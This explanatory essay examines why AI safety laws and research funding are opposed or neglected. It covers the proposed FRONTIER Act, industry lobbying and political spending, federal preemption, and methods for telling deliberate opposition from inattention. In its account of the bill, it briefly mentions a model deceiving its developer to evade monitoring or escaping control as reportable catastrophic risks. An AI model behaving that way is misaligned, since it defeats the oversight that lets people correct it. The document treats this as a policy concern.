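# Why industry, governments and the public oppose or neglect AI safety regulation and research funding

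## What is being opposed, and the forms resistance takes

An AI safety measure is a law, rule or funded research programme meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. For example, a model could give someone the help they lacked to make a biological weapon, break into computer networks without a person directing it, or become impossible for its own developer to control. These measures mostly affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

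Many proposals of this kind have failed since 2023. Their supporters often blame industry opposition, which accounts for some of the failures. But most bills on any subject fail, and the outcome alone reveals little about the cause. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 AI bills, on all sorts of topics, that US state legislators introduced in 2025. Of those, 131 became law. The count doesn't separate the other bills into those that were blocked and those that got little attention.

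### What a safety law requires

The same few duties recur across proposals. Developers must publish a plan for managing the worst risks, test their models for dangerous abilities, tell the government when something goes wrong, and let an outsider check their work. Some proposals add liability, so that people harmed by a model can sue. Some give an official the power to block a model.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, is an example that has most of these. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It is not law. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including fine-tuning, and larger companies would have more duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's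 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Who falls in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model | A public report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | A published risk plan; a yearly outside audit; registration; reports on catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use |
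| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

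In its risk plan, a company states the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, how it tests against them, and how it uses the results to decide on release. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these plans. The auditor checks each year whether the company followed its plan. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the plan is good enough, and must report at least every six months. Under the bill, a plan is good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could pass with a model that still carried some chance of disaster.

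A developer has 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department once it has good reason to believe one has happened. If someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

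The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for most of the other duties.

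The Act does not require developers to get permission before each release. The forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong enforcement power attached. That seems right, because nearly every duty produces information and only the emergency order halts anything. A company could readily accept the reporting duties and still strongly oppose the order.

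Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which address liability for AI-enabled hacking. The strictest of these bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. "AI safety regulation" therefore covers measures ranging from a web page to a ban, and a person who opposes the ban may not object to the web page.

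### What research money pays for

Safety research funding pays for researchers' time and a lot of computing power. The work includes tests for dangerous abilities, methods for seeing what goes on inside a model, training that keeps a model following its instructions, and ways to supervise systems whose output people struggle to check. Developers fund some of this themselves, while governments and charities fund work outside the companies.

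The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the federal standards agency, does part of the US government's work on AI safety. By May 2026, according to the National Law Review, it had begun signing voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate models for cyber, biological, chemical and other dangers.

Resistance to funding AI safety research leaves fewer records than resistance to a law. A bill has a text, a committee and usually some letters against it. There are no such records for funding that nobody proposed, so neglect is hard to document even when people suspect it.

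### Who takes part

Frontier developers disagree about how strict AI regulation should be. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has backed Leading the Future, a political spending network that wants light federal rules. Anthropic has helped to fund a rival, Public First, which wants stricter ones. Venture investors are also involved, and one firm, Andreessen Horowitz, launched Leading the Future.

Chip makers, above all Nvidia, have fought mainly over limits on exports to China. These limits are a borderline case of AI safety regulation, since their main purpose is to hold back a rival state, though they also determine who can train a frontier model. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive at a December 2026 hearing that the company had, by the senator's own figure, spent $5 million and hired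 dozens of lobbyists to fight one of Banks's export bills.

A trade association lobbies for many companies at once, often taking positions that its members do not state themselves. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote to Connecticut's governor asking him to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Such a letter is much stronger evidence of the association's position than of any one member's.

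Congress and the fifty state legislatures write the laws. Presidents, governors and their agencies can sign or veto bills, issue their own orders, or pressure legislatures. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and the bill died in that chamber.

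Voters come last in most accounts, partly because of salience, meaning how much weight an issue carries in a person's vote or a legislator's time, regardless of which side they take. In a November 2026 exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined two subjects, so the 56% could include people who were angry only about data centers raising their electricity bills.

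Supporters of regulation also have interests. Anthropic would have to obey the rules it campaigns for, but rules that a rich company can afford to follow may keep poorer competitors out of the market. Regulatory capture means rules that serve the regulated industry at the public's expense, and companies that ask for rules can be suspected of it as much as companies that fight them.

### Preemption, and how money enters

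Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presents this as a uniform national standard that avoids a patchwork of state rules. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce their general laws.

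On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a revised outline with floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the change. Obernolte had not signed on to the revised outline, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

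A vote for a federal bill with a preemption clause is hard to interpret, because the legislator may want national safety rules, want to override stronger state rules, or both.

In the United States, lobbying disclosures and super PACs leave a record of who paid for what. The law requires lobbying disclosures to report who paid whom to lobby, how much, and on which issues, but not which side the client took. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending on the 2026 elections at $54 million or more and Public First's at more than $63 million, so by these figures the side asking for regulation, Public First, was not outspent.

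### Five things that pass for opposition, and one that passes for neglect

A hypothetical state bill would require every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year. It dies in committee without a vote, and each of the fictional people described below helped block it.

One senator would not vote for any draft of an AI safety bill because she rejects its goal. She thinks talk of AI catastrophe is science fiction and that preventing it is not the law's job.

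*Rejecting the instrument.* A committee member may take the danger seriously but oppose an audit bill because he believes that auditors cannot yet measure the danger and that the audits would become a paperwork exercise. He would readily vote for a liability bill.

*Backing a weaker substitute.* A company's lobbyist praises the aims of the bill and offers the sponsor a one-page voluntary pledge in its place.

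Resistance can take the form of *deprioritisation*. For example, a committee chairwoman might read an AI safety bill and think it sound, but give her last hearing of the session to flood relief.

*Inattention.* A junior member has never opened the file. Nobody has asked him about AI audits, and he could not say what one was.

*Anticipated reaction.* The last senator would like the bill to pass, but she stays silent because a colleague elsewhere faced millions of dollars of hostile advertising after writing a similar one. No company has contacted her, and an observer in the gallery could not tell her apart from the senator who never opened the file.

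Deliberate opposition means knowingly acting to block, weaken or delay a measure, whatever the motive. The senator who thinks the danger imaginary, the one who doubts auditors and the lobbyist with the pledge all fit once they act on their views. The term is not an accusation, since the one who doubts auditors may well be right. The chairwoman, the junior member and the frightened senator do not fit. The frightened senator is not inattentive either, because she has considered the matter fully, and a briefing would help the junior member but not her.

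Real cases are harder to classify. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 at which a Utah legislator, the head of CCIA and a privacy advocate all agreed that AI needs more oversight, but disagreed about who should write the rules and whether federal law should override the states. None of them openly rejected the goal, but judging whether people mean what they say requires evidence beyond their speeches and votes.

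Weaker substitutes are the hardest form of resistance to identify. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord, promising internal controls, outside audits and risk reviews. The accord is voluntary, and the president called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It is a substitute in the sense used here if it takes the place of a binding law, but a first step if such a law follows. A sponsor who cuts her own bill to win the last few votes also backs a weaker measure, even though she does not oppose regulation.

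Anticipated reaction leaves almost no direct evidence, because the powerful party has said nothing to the person who holds back. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* repeats Sacha Haworth's argument that the Leading the Future network sought to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". Haworth is a critic from the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for tighter rules on the industry. She was giving her view of the network's purpose, and her remark does not establish that any particular legislator kept quiet because of the network.

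### Main decisions, 2023 to December 2026

Broadband Breakfast, Crowell & Moring and Lau and colleagues supply many of the American dates from July 2025 onward.

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that makes developers of the largest models report safety-test results to the government.
- 1 November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agree a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
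- 17 May 2024: Colorado's governor signs the state's AI Act.
- 1 August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a frontier safety bill.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- August 2025: Andreessen Horowitz launches Leading the Future, with more than $100 million behind it.
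- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a narrower frontier safety law.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law.
- 12 February 2026: The White House writes against Utah's HB 286.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
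- 14 May 2026: Colorado replaces its AI Act with a lighter law based on notices.
- 4 June 2026: A House draft proposes a three-year preemption of state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release.
- 1 July 2026: The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation.
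- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- September 2026: Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six technology companies sign the voluntary White House accord.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
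- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes the outline that converts the FRONTIER Act to floor preemption.
- 3 December 2026: The last committee chairman whose consent was necessary agrees to put three chip-export bills into the annual defence package, which Congress has yet to pass.

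## How researchers tell deliberate opposition from inattention

Every event in that chronology left a record, such as a vote, a veto or a letter. A bill that nobody introduces leaves no record, and one that dies without a vote leaves very little. In the audit bill example, the senator who thought the danger was imaginary and the junior member who never opened the file would look the same in the legislature's journal, though a briefing could win over only the junior member.

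Political scientists have argued about how to study inaction since the early 1960s, mostly using American towns and cities. Their methods carry over to AI policy with some adjustment.

### Power that leaves no record

The argument began with a study of New Haven, Connecticut. According to the political theorist Lukes (2012), Robert Dahl and his colleagues tested whether an elite ran the city by checking whose preferences had prevailed on the key issues. Different groups won on different issues, so the researchers concluded that there was no such elite. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this method counts only the disputes that reach a decision, and that powerful people may stop a dispute long before then.

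In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined nondecision-making, which they thought Dahl had missed. It happens when a community's dominant values, accepted procedures or existing power relations keep a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide. This differs from deciding not to act. A chairwoman who reads an AI bill and shelves it has made a decision, but if nobody drafts the bill because everyone assumes it would go nowhere, researchers have no decision to study.

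Their example is a small town that the sociologists Vidich and Bensman studied under the name Springdale. Its school administrators had real complaints but never raised them, so nobody had ruled against them. They knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that people outside their profession held most of the leading posts. Staying silent for such reasons is called anticipated reaction, and in Springdale it required no company or money.

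Bachrach and Baratz also list conditions that must hold before a threat gives one party power over another. These conditions help test a claim that a legislator stayed silent out of fear. She must know what the powerful party wants from her, see the threatened loss as a loss, mind it more than what she would give up by complying, and believe that the threat is serious. A retiring senator has little to fear from hostile advertising, so if she is as silent as her colleagues, fear poorly explains her silence. Bachrach and Baratz also mention someone who grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants, then learns that he misread the other person or that no punishment was coming. Similarly, a legislator could drop an AI bill to avoid a fight that no company had planned.

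Lukes (2021), in *Power*, first published in the 1970s, sorts these positions into three "dimensions". In Dahl's one-dimensional view, power is identified by who wins open disputes. The two-dimensional view adds control of the agenda but still requires a grievance, even if people hold it only in private. Lukes's own three-dimensional view adds cases in which people have no grievance because power has shaped what they want or can imagine.

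A company could exercise all three kinds of power over AI law. It could defeat a bill in a floor vote, it could get a committee chairman never to schedule the bill, or its advertising could, over years, make voluntary pledges seem so natural that voters never think of asking for a law. Lukes allows that the third can happen without anyone intending it, and in that case it is not deliberate opposition in the sense used here.

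### Clean air in two steel towns

Lukes's best evidence comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 book, *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*. Crenson asked why some American cities took up air pollution as a political issue much later than others. He showed that differences in pollution levels and in the kind of people who lived there could not explain all of the delay. Then he compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to control its air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962.

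Gary was a one-company town. US Steel had built it and was responsible for its prosperity, and a strong party organisation ran its politics. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. In Crenson's account, US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep air pollution from coming up as an issue in Gary for a long time, because people expected the company to object. The issue eventually surfaced, largely because state or federal authorities were threatening to step in. US Steel still influenced the ordinance's contents, though it seldom intervened directly.

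One campaigner remembered that US Steel's executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, and then do nothing either way. "If only there had been a fight," he said, something might have come of it. A researcher counting the company's lobbying visits would have found very few and might have concluded that it did not care.

A comparison of two cities is limited evidence, particularly when they differ in party organisation as well as in who owned the mills. Crenson therefore also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was less likely to become one where industry stayed silent about it. It also got less attention where people were preoccupied with business and industrial development. This last finding suggests deprioritisation, which could produce the same thirteen-year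 delay even if nobody feared US Steel.

Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, asks why Ohio, a pioneer in the field, fell behind New Jersey after the Second World War when both states were heavily industrial and worried about their economies. She points to the institutions each state had inherited. A legislature with no committee or agency suited to a problem may neglect it for reasons unrelated to any company's power, and this could be true of AI too.

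### Can anyone refute a claim about hidden power?

Dahl's defenders thought this line of research was hopeless. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen, and asked which of them a researcher should study. He would accept outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get, but not ones that an outsider picked as important. Raymond Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts that people would demand something when left alone, and they don't demand it, then either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and he thought a researcher had no way to tell which.

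The objection is serious for anyone who blames industry for the absence of AI laws. Someone convinced that AI is dangerous will be tempted to treat a missing law as proof that somebody suppressed it. They can then take lobbying as evidence of companies' power and the absence of lobbying as evidence of even greater power, so no observation could count against their theory.

Lukes replies that the difficulty of showing that power was at work does not prove that it wasn't. That is true of anything hard to detect, so it adds little to his case. His better argument is that every claim about power, including Dahl's, contains a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened otherwise. When two sides fight openly, the counterfactual is obvious, because the loser would have done what it was asking to do. Where there is no open fight, a researcher has to supply a reason to think that people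 would have acted differently and a mechanism that stopped them. Crenson used East Chicago to suggest what Gary might have done, and offered US Steel's reputation as the mechanism. His theory could also be tested, since it would have been wrong if cities with powerful industries had taken up pollution as an issue as readily as the rest.

This reply defends Crenson's kind of study, but not every claim about hidden power. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate nondecisions caused by covert control from those caused by a general bias in the system. That distinction is central to understanding AI research funding. A programme might go unfunded because a company quietly asked an appropriator to drop it, or because budgets tend to repeat what was in them the year before.

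Lukes concedes that Gary was an easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned, or that they would choose clean air if they could, at least where it didn't cost them their jobs. AI is a harder case because the worst harms that safety measures are meant to prevent have not happened, and informed people disagree about how likely they are. A voter who has never asked for an AI audit law may have considered the idea and decided against it. The part of Crenson's method that transfers best is comparison, because fifty state legislatures face similar proposals but have different industries nearby.

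### What each explanation predicts

Explanations that fit one silent session usually lead to different predictions about something else. The table divides deliberate opponents into those protecting their income and those who think a measure is unwise, because the two groups should sometimes behave differently.

| Evidence | Opposition from interest | Opposition from conviction | Inattention | Deprioritisation | Anticipated reaction |
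|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or effort spent | Rises with what the actor stands to lose | Some, even with little at stake | None | Little here, plenty on other issues | None against the measure |
| Response to new information | Slight, unless it changes the cost | Real, if it bears on the objection | Large | Slight, unless it makes the matter urgent | Slight, unless it shows that retaliation is unlikely |
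| Public and private statements | May differ, with more talk of cost in private | Match | Few of either | Match | Differ: sympathy in private, silence in public |
| Once the stated objection is met | A new objection appears | Opposition ends | No objection to meet | Acts when time or money frees up | Still silent until the threat lifts |
| When the cost falls on someone else | Opposition fades | Opposition continues | No change | No change | Depends on whether the feared party still minds |

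Suppose a company says it opposes an audit bill because the bill would crush start-ups, and the sponsor then exempts every start-up. If the company drops its opposition, its objection was probably sincere. If it now says that audits would leak trade secrets, it is reasonable to suspect that the first objection was a pretext, though a company can honestly hold two objections and lead with the more popular one. Researchers can apply this test to the FRONTIER Act, because its revenue and spending thresholds exempt smaller developers from most of its duties.

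The row on money is the easiest to fill in, using lobbying disclosures, although they don't show which side the client took. An empty filing also may not mean indifference, as US Steel's silence shows. Private statements are much harder to get. They usually come from leaks, court cases or interviews years later, and the people interviewed have reputations to protect.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

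Researchers who study one case in depth often use process tracing. They follow the events step by step and ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true, and how likely it would be if the explanation were false.

A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if an explanation is true. For example, a company that deliberately blocked a bill must have known about the bill before it failed. An investigator who learns that the company first heard of the bill a month later can drop the explanation. Finding that the company did know in time supports the explanation only a little, because many companies know about bills and don't try to block them.

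In a smoking-gun test, researchers look for evidence that would nearly prove deliberate opposition, such as an email in which an executive tells a lobbyist to get a bill killed. Failing to find such an email means little, since most opponents never write one and most outsiders would never see it if they did.

An invented example shows how the two pieces of evidence differ. An investigator starts with a probability of 0.5 that the company blocked the bill. The company would have known of the bill in time with probability 0.98 if it blocked the bill and 0.5 if it didn't. Finding that it knew raises the probability that it blocked the bill to 0.66, while finding that it didn't know lowers it to 0.04. The investigator would find the email with probability 0.2 if the company blocked the bill and 0.01 if it didn't. Finding the email raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, while searching and finding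 nothing lowers it only to 0.45.

A document that seems to prove industry influence may be weaker evidence than it appears. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission, because the railroads could make the commission useful to them. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads controlled the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it proves only that one interested observer predicted this. A leaked memo in which an AI company plans to shape a bill would need the same caution, because plans often fail.

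### One briefing, worked through

The same arithmetic applies to a legislator who has said nothing about AI safety. To begin with, treat inattention and deliberate opposition as the only explanations and give each a probability of 0.5. Someone then briefs her on the dangers, and a few weeks later she sponsors a safety bill. Assume that an inattentive legislator would do this with probability 0.4, and an opponent with probability 0.05. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability that she had simply not been paying attention:

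(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.2 ÷ 0.225 ≈ 0.89

Her sponsorship is eight times as probable under inattention as under opposition, so the odds of inattention over opposition rise from even to 8 to 1. This estimate is only as reliable as the assumed numbers, and it changes considerably when they do.

| Starting probability of inattention | Chance she sponsors if inattentive | Chance she sponsors if opposed | Probability of inattention after she sponsors |
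|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

An opponent might sponsor a safety bill to put a weak measure in place before a strong one arrives, or to override stricter state laws. So a 0.05 probability that an opponent would sponsor the bill is believable if it requires a licensed verifier and heavy penalties, but much too low if it asks companies to publish a web page. The last row matters when there is already good reason to suspect that the sponsor is an opponent, for example because she has voted against every similar bill. Even a likelihood ratio of eight then leaves it nearly undecided whether she is one.

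If the legislator stays silent after the briefing, the evidence is weaker. With the original numbers, silence has a probability of 0.6 if she was inattentive and 0.95 if she is opposed, so the probability of inattention falls from 0.5 to about 0.39. Campaigners who conclude that a legislator must be hostile because she did nothing after their visit are drawing too strong a conclusion.

Two explanations are also too few. A fuller calculation might start by giving inattention, opposition, deprioritisation and anticipated reaction a probability of a quarter each. If a legislator with other priorities would sponsor the bill with probability 0.15, and one who fears the reaction with probability 0.05, then sponsorship makes inattention about 62% likely, compared with 89% when there are only two explanations. In practice nobody knows these likelihoods precisely, and advocates tend to brief people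 they already expect to be friendly, which makes briefings look more successful than they are. The calculation is mainly useful for making researchers state their assumptions so that others can dispute them.

### Measuring who got what they wanted

Process tracing takes months for a single bill. To cover many bills, researchers often measure preference attainment by comparing what each party asked for with the outcome. Suppose the rules are scored from 0, meaning no new duties, to 10, meaning the bill as its sponsor introduced it. If a company wants 0, the sponsor wants 10 and the final law scores 3, the company got most of what it wanted.

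This method picks up influence through any channel, including unrecorded private meetings, but it can't distinguish influence from luck. The governor may have wanted a 3 all along, in which case the company's lobbying made no difference. Parties also exaggerate their demands as a bargaining tactic. And if the sponsor expected opposition and halved the bill before introducing it, the scale starts from the cut version and misses the company's largest success.

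*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews large-scale attempts to compare public comments with the final rules of US agencies. The computational studies find at best weak associations between what commenters request and what the rules contain. An agency's mention of a comment also doesn't show that the comment changed the rule. In an analysis of 854 federal rules that the paper describes, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

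Another approach, which researchers call attributed influence, is to ask people who was influential. Insiders know things that no document contains, but a lobbyist may exaggerate his influence to impress clients, and an official may deny having yielded to anyone. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. That may well be true, but a conscientious official would also want to say so.

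Another problem with attributed influence is that it measures reputation, which can be out of date or undeserved. This matters less in studies of anticipated reaction. Crenson needed to know whether leaders in Gary believed US Steel was powerful, because in his theory the belief itself kept them quiet.

### The standard of proof for capture

People who think that an AI law serves the companies it regulates often call it captured. Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists make this charge far too easily, and they set a high bar for it. Anyone alleging capture should:

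- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone else to show it wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, and intended to cause the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry benefits from a regulation does not meet these requirements, because every regulation leaves somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss criticise the economist Kip Viscusi on this ground. He noticed that large textile firms that already met federal limits on cotton dust had stopped asking for changes to them, and inferred that the firms liked how the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule can survive because of inertia, public support, or the many points at which American institutions block change. The same caution applies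 when a frontier developer asks for safety rules it can easily afford.

Their definition of capture covers both weakening rules and creating rules that shut out competitors. They call the weakening "corrosive capture" and give federal preemption of state mortgage laws as one example of how it can happen. They think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to count, since voters have some say over those bodies. On that view, a company that openly persuades a legislature to reject an AI bill has successfully opposed it, but calling this "capture" is a further accusation that would need its own evidence.

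The public interest is the hardest of the three to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket comparing policy with the statutes that Congress has passed and the president has signed, to see whether it has drifted from them towards the industry. The same comparison could work for a state AI safety law already in force, such as California's SB 53, but not for a bill that never passed. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* notes that scholars have not found an objective test for capture because the usual definitions contain a value judgement.

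Carpenter and Moss admit that their requirements will miss some real cases, but they think over-diagnosis is the more common error now. They regard the old federal board that controlled which airlines could fly as the closest American example, and even there they find the industry's part hard to prove.

### Why motive is harder to establish than opposition

A letter asking the governor to veto a bill may be enough to show that a company opposed it, but the company's motive is much harder to establish. An audit requirement could cost a frontier developer a lot of money, and its executives may also sincerely believe that the audits are useless. Suppose a company that cared only about profit would fight the bill with probability 0.9, and a company that sincerely thought the bill was bad would fight it with the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing the company fight the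 bill, or even fifty bills like it, gives an observer no evidence about which motive it has.

Researchers can tell principled opposition from self-interest only when the two would lead to different behaviour. A company that objects to audits on principle should object even when they would burden only its rivals. A company protecting its profits should not, although it might if it expected to be audited next. A position is good evidence of conviction if somebody held it before having any money at stake. So is a position that goes against its holder's interests, unless the holder gains more from the reputation it brings.

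All of this applies equally to supporters. If a rich developer campaigns for rules that it can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't, either self-interest or conviction could explain the campaign. The same two motives could explain the support of a safety researcher whose grants depend on people taking the danger seriously.

Motive also matters when researchers allege regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss write that there is no capture unless an industry "actively and knowingly" pushes regulation away from the public interest. Read strictly, this definition would exclude a company that sincerely believed it was protecting the public, even if it was wrong. But researchers can establish that opposition was deliberate without determining what anyone believed about the public interest.

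Self-interest and belief may not be separate. Carpenter and Moss describe how a regulator who deals constantly with an industry can come to share the views of the people in it without fully realizing it. A company's own staff hear its arguments far more often than a regulator does. When critics objected that they would need to read minds, Bachrach and Baratz answered that courts infer intent from conduct every day. But they also described a young man who always obeys his rich uncle, perhaps because he admires wealth and perhaps because he hopes to inherit. They doubted that someone in that position could honestly say which.

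## Commercial interest: why companies resist safety rules, and why some ask for them

Outsiders may not know a company's motives, but they can work out its financial interests and check whether its public positions match them. An AI developer usually has an interest in doing less safety work than the public would want, because a disaster would mostly hurt other people. Economists use the term "externality" for this kind of harm, which falls on people who had no say in causing it.

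### How much safety a company will buy

Suppose a developer does an amount s of safety work, at a cost of c(s). The chance that its model causes a disaster is p(s), and the disaster would do damage worth H. The developer would bear only a share λ of the damage, through lawsuits, lost customers or bankruptcy. It therefore wants to keep c(s) + λp(s)H as low as possible, and it adds safety work until a little more would cost as much as it saves:

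c'(s) = −λp'(s)H

The public bears all of the damage, so from its point of view the work should continue until

c'(s) = −p'(s)H

The minus signs are there because p falls as s rises. If each extra unit of safety work lowers p by less than the one before, a developer with a λ below 1 stops too early.

In a hypothetical case, a $50 million measure would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, so it is worth $100 million to society. A company with only $10 billion to lose has a λ of 0.1, so the measure is worth $10 million to the company, and it won't spend the $50 million. λ would have to reach 0.5 for the company to break even.

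A liability law could raise λ by letting victims sue for the full damage, which gives companies a reason to fight it. But no court can collect $100 billion from a company that owns $10 billion. A much richer company could pay, though victims would still have to prove that its model caused the harm.

Companies are more reluctant to adopt a safety measure if it delays a release. Suppose a measure costs a company $50 million to carry out, and the delay costs it another $120 million in profit, of which $100 million goes to rivals who release first. The company loses $170 million in total. Society loses only $70 million, ignoring what customers lose by waiting, because the other $100 million only moves from the company to its rivals.

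If a rule made every developer take the same measure, including foreign rivals, no rival would gain an advantage and each company's cost would fall to $70 million. A company that counted only its own losses would still oppose the rule. But executives who cared about the full $100 million benefit would support the rule at $70 million, even though they would refuse to act alone at $170 million. A developer can therefore race its rivals while sincerely asking for a law that would slow everyone down.

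Outside audits also carry a risk for companies, because an auditor may see training methods that a rival would pay for. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), prefers federal to state rules on independent assessments, partly so that consistent standards govern access to "highly sensitive information".

An executive who thinks the $50 million measure would cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points will also value it at $10 million, even if he counts all the harm to the public.

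### What compliance would cost

Most published estimates of the cost of complying with frontier AI rules are small compared with the cost of the models. The Future Society, which was arguing for strict rules at the time, estimated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) that complying with a strict European Parliament draft would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it assumed five extra staff for three months, an outside evaluation at about €100,000, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was roughly €0.8 million, or €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The percentages are probably too low, because The Future Society compared these sums with the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. It also didn't estimate the cost of delay.

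An opponent's estimate is similar. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate the work required by New York's RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $148 an hour for outside consultants, even the highest estimate comes to about $416,000, and the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train.

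Language models' estimates of paperwork hours are weak evidence. Rinehart had used the method before, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), and called the results "heroic". There he was checking the Commerce Department's estimate for a reporting rule under Biden's executive order, which worked out to 333 hours a year per company. CCIA and two other business groups had told the department that this was far too low. The language models' estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year.

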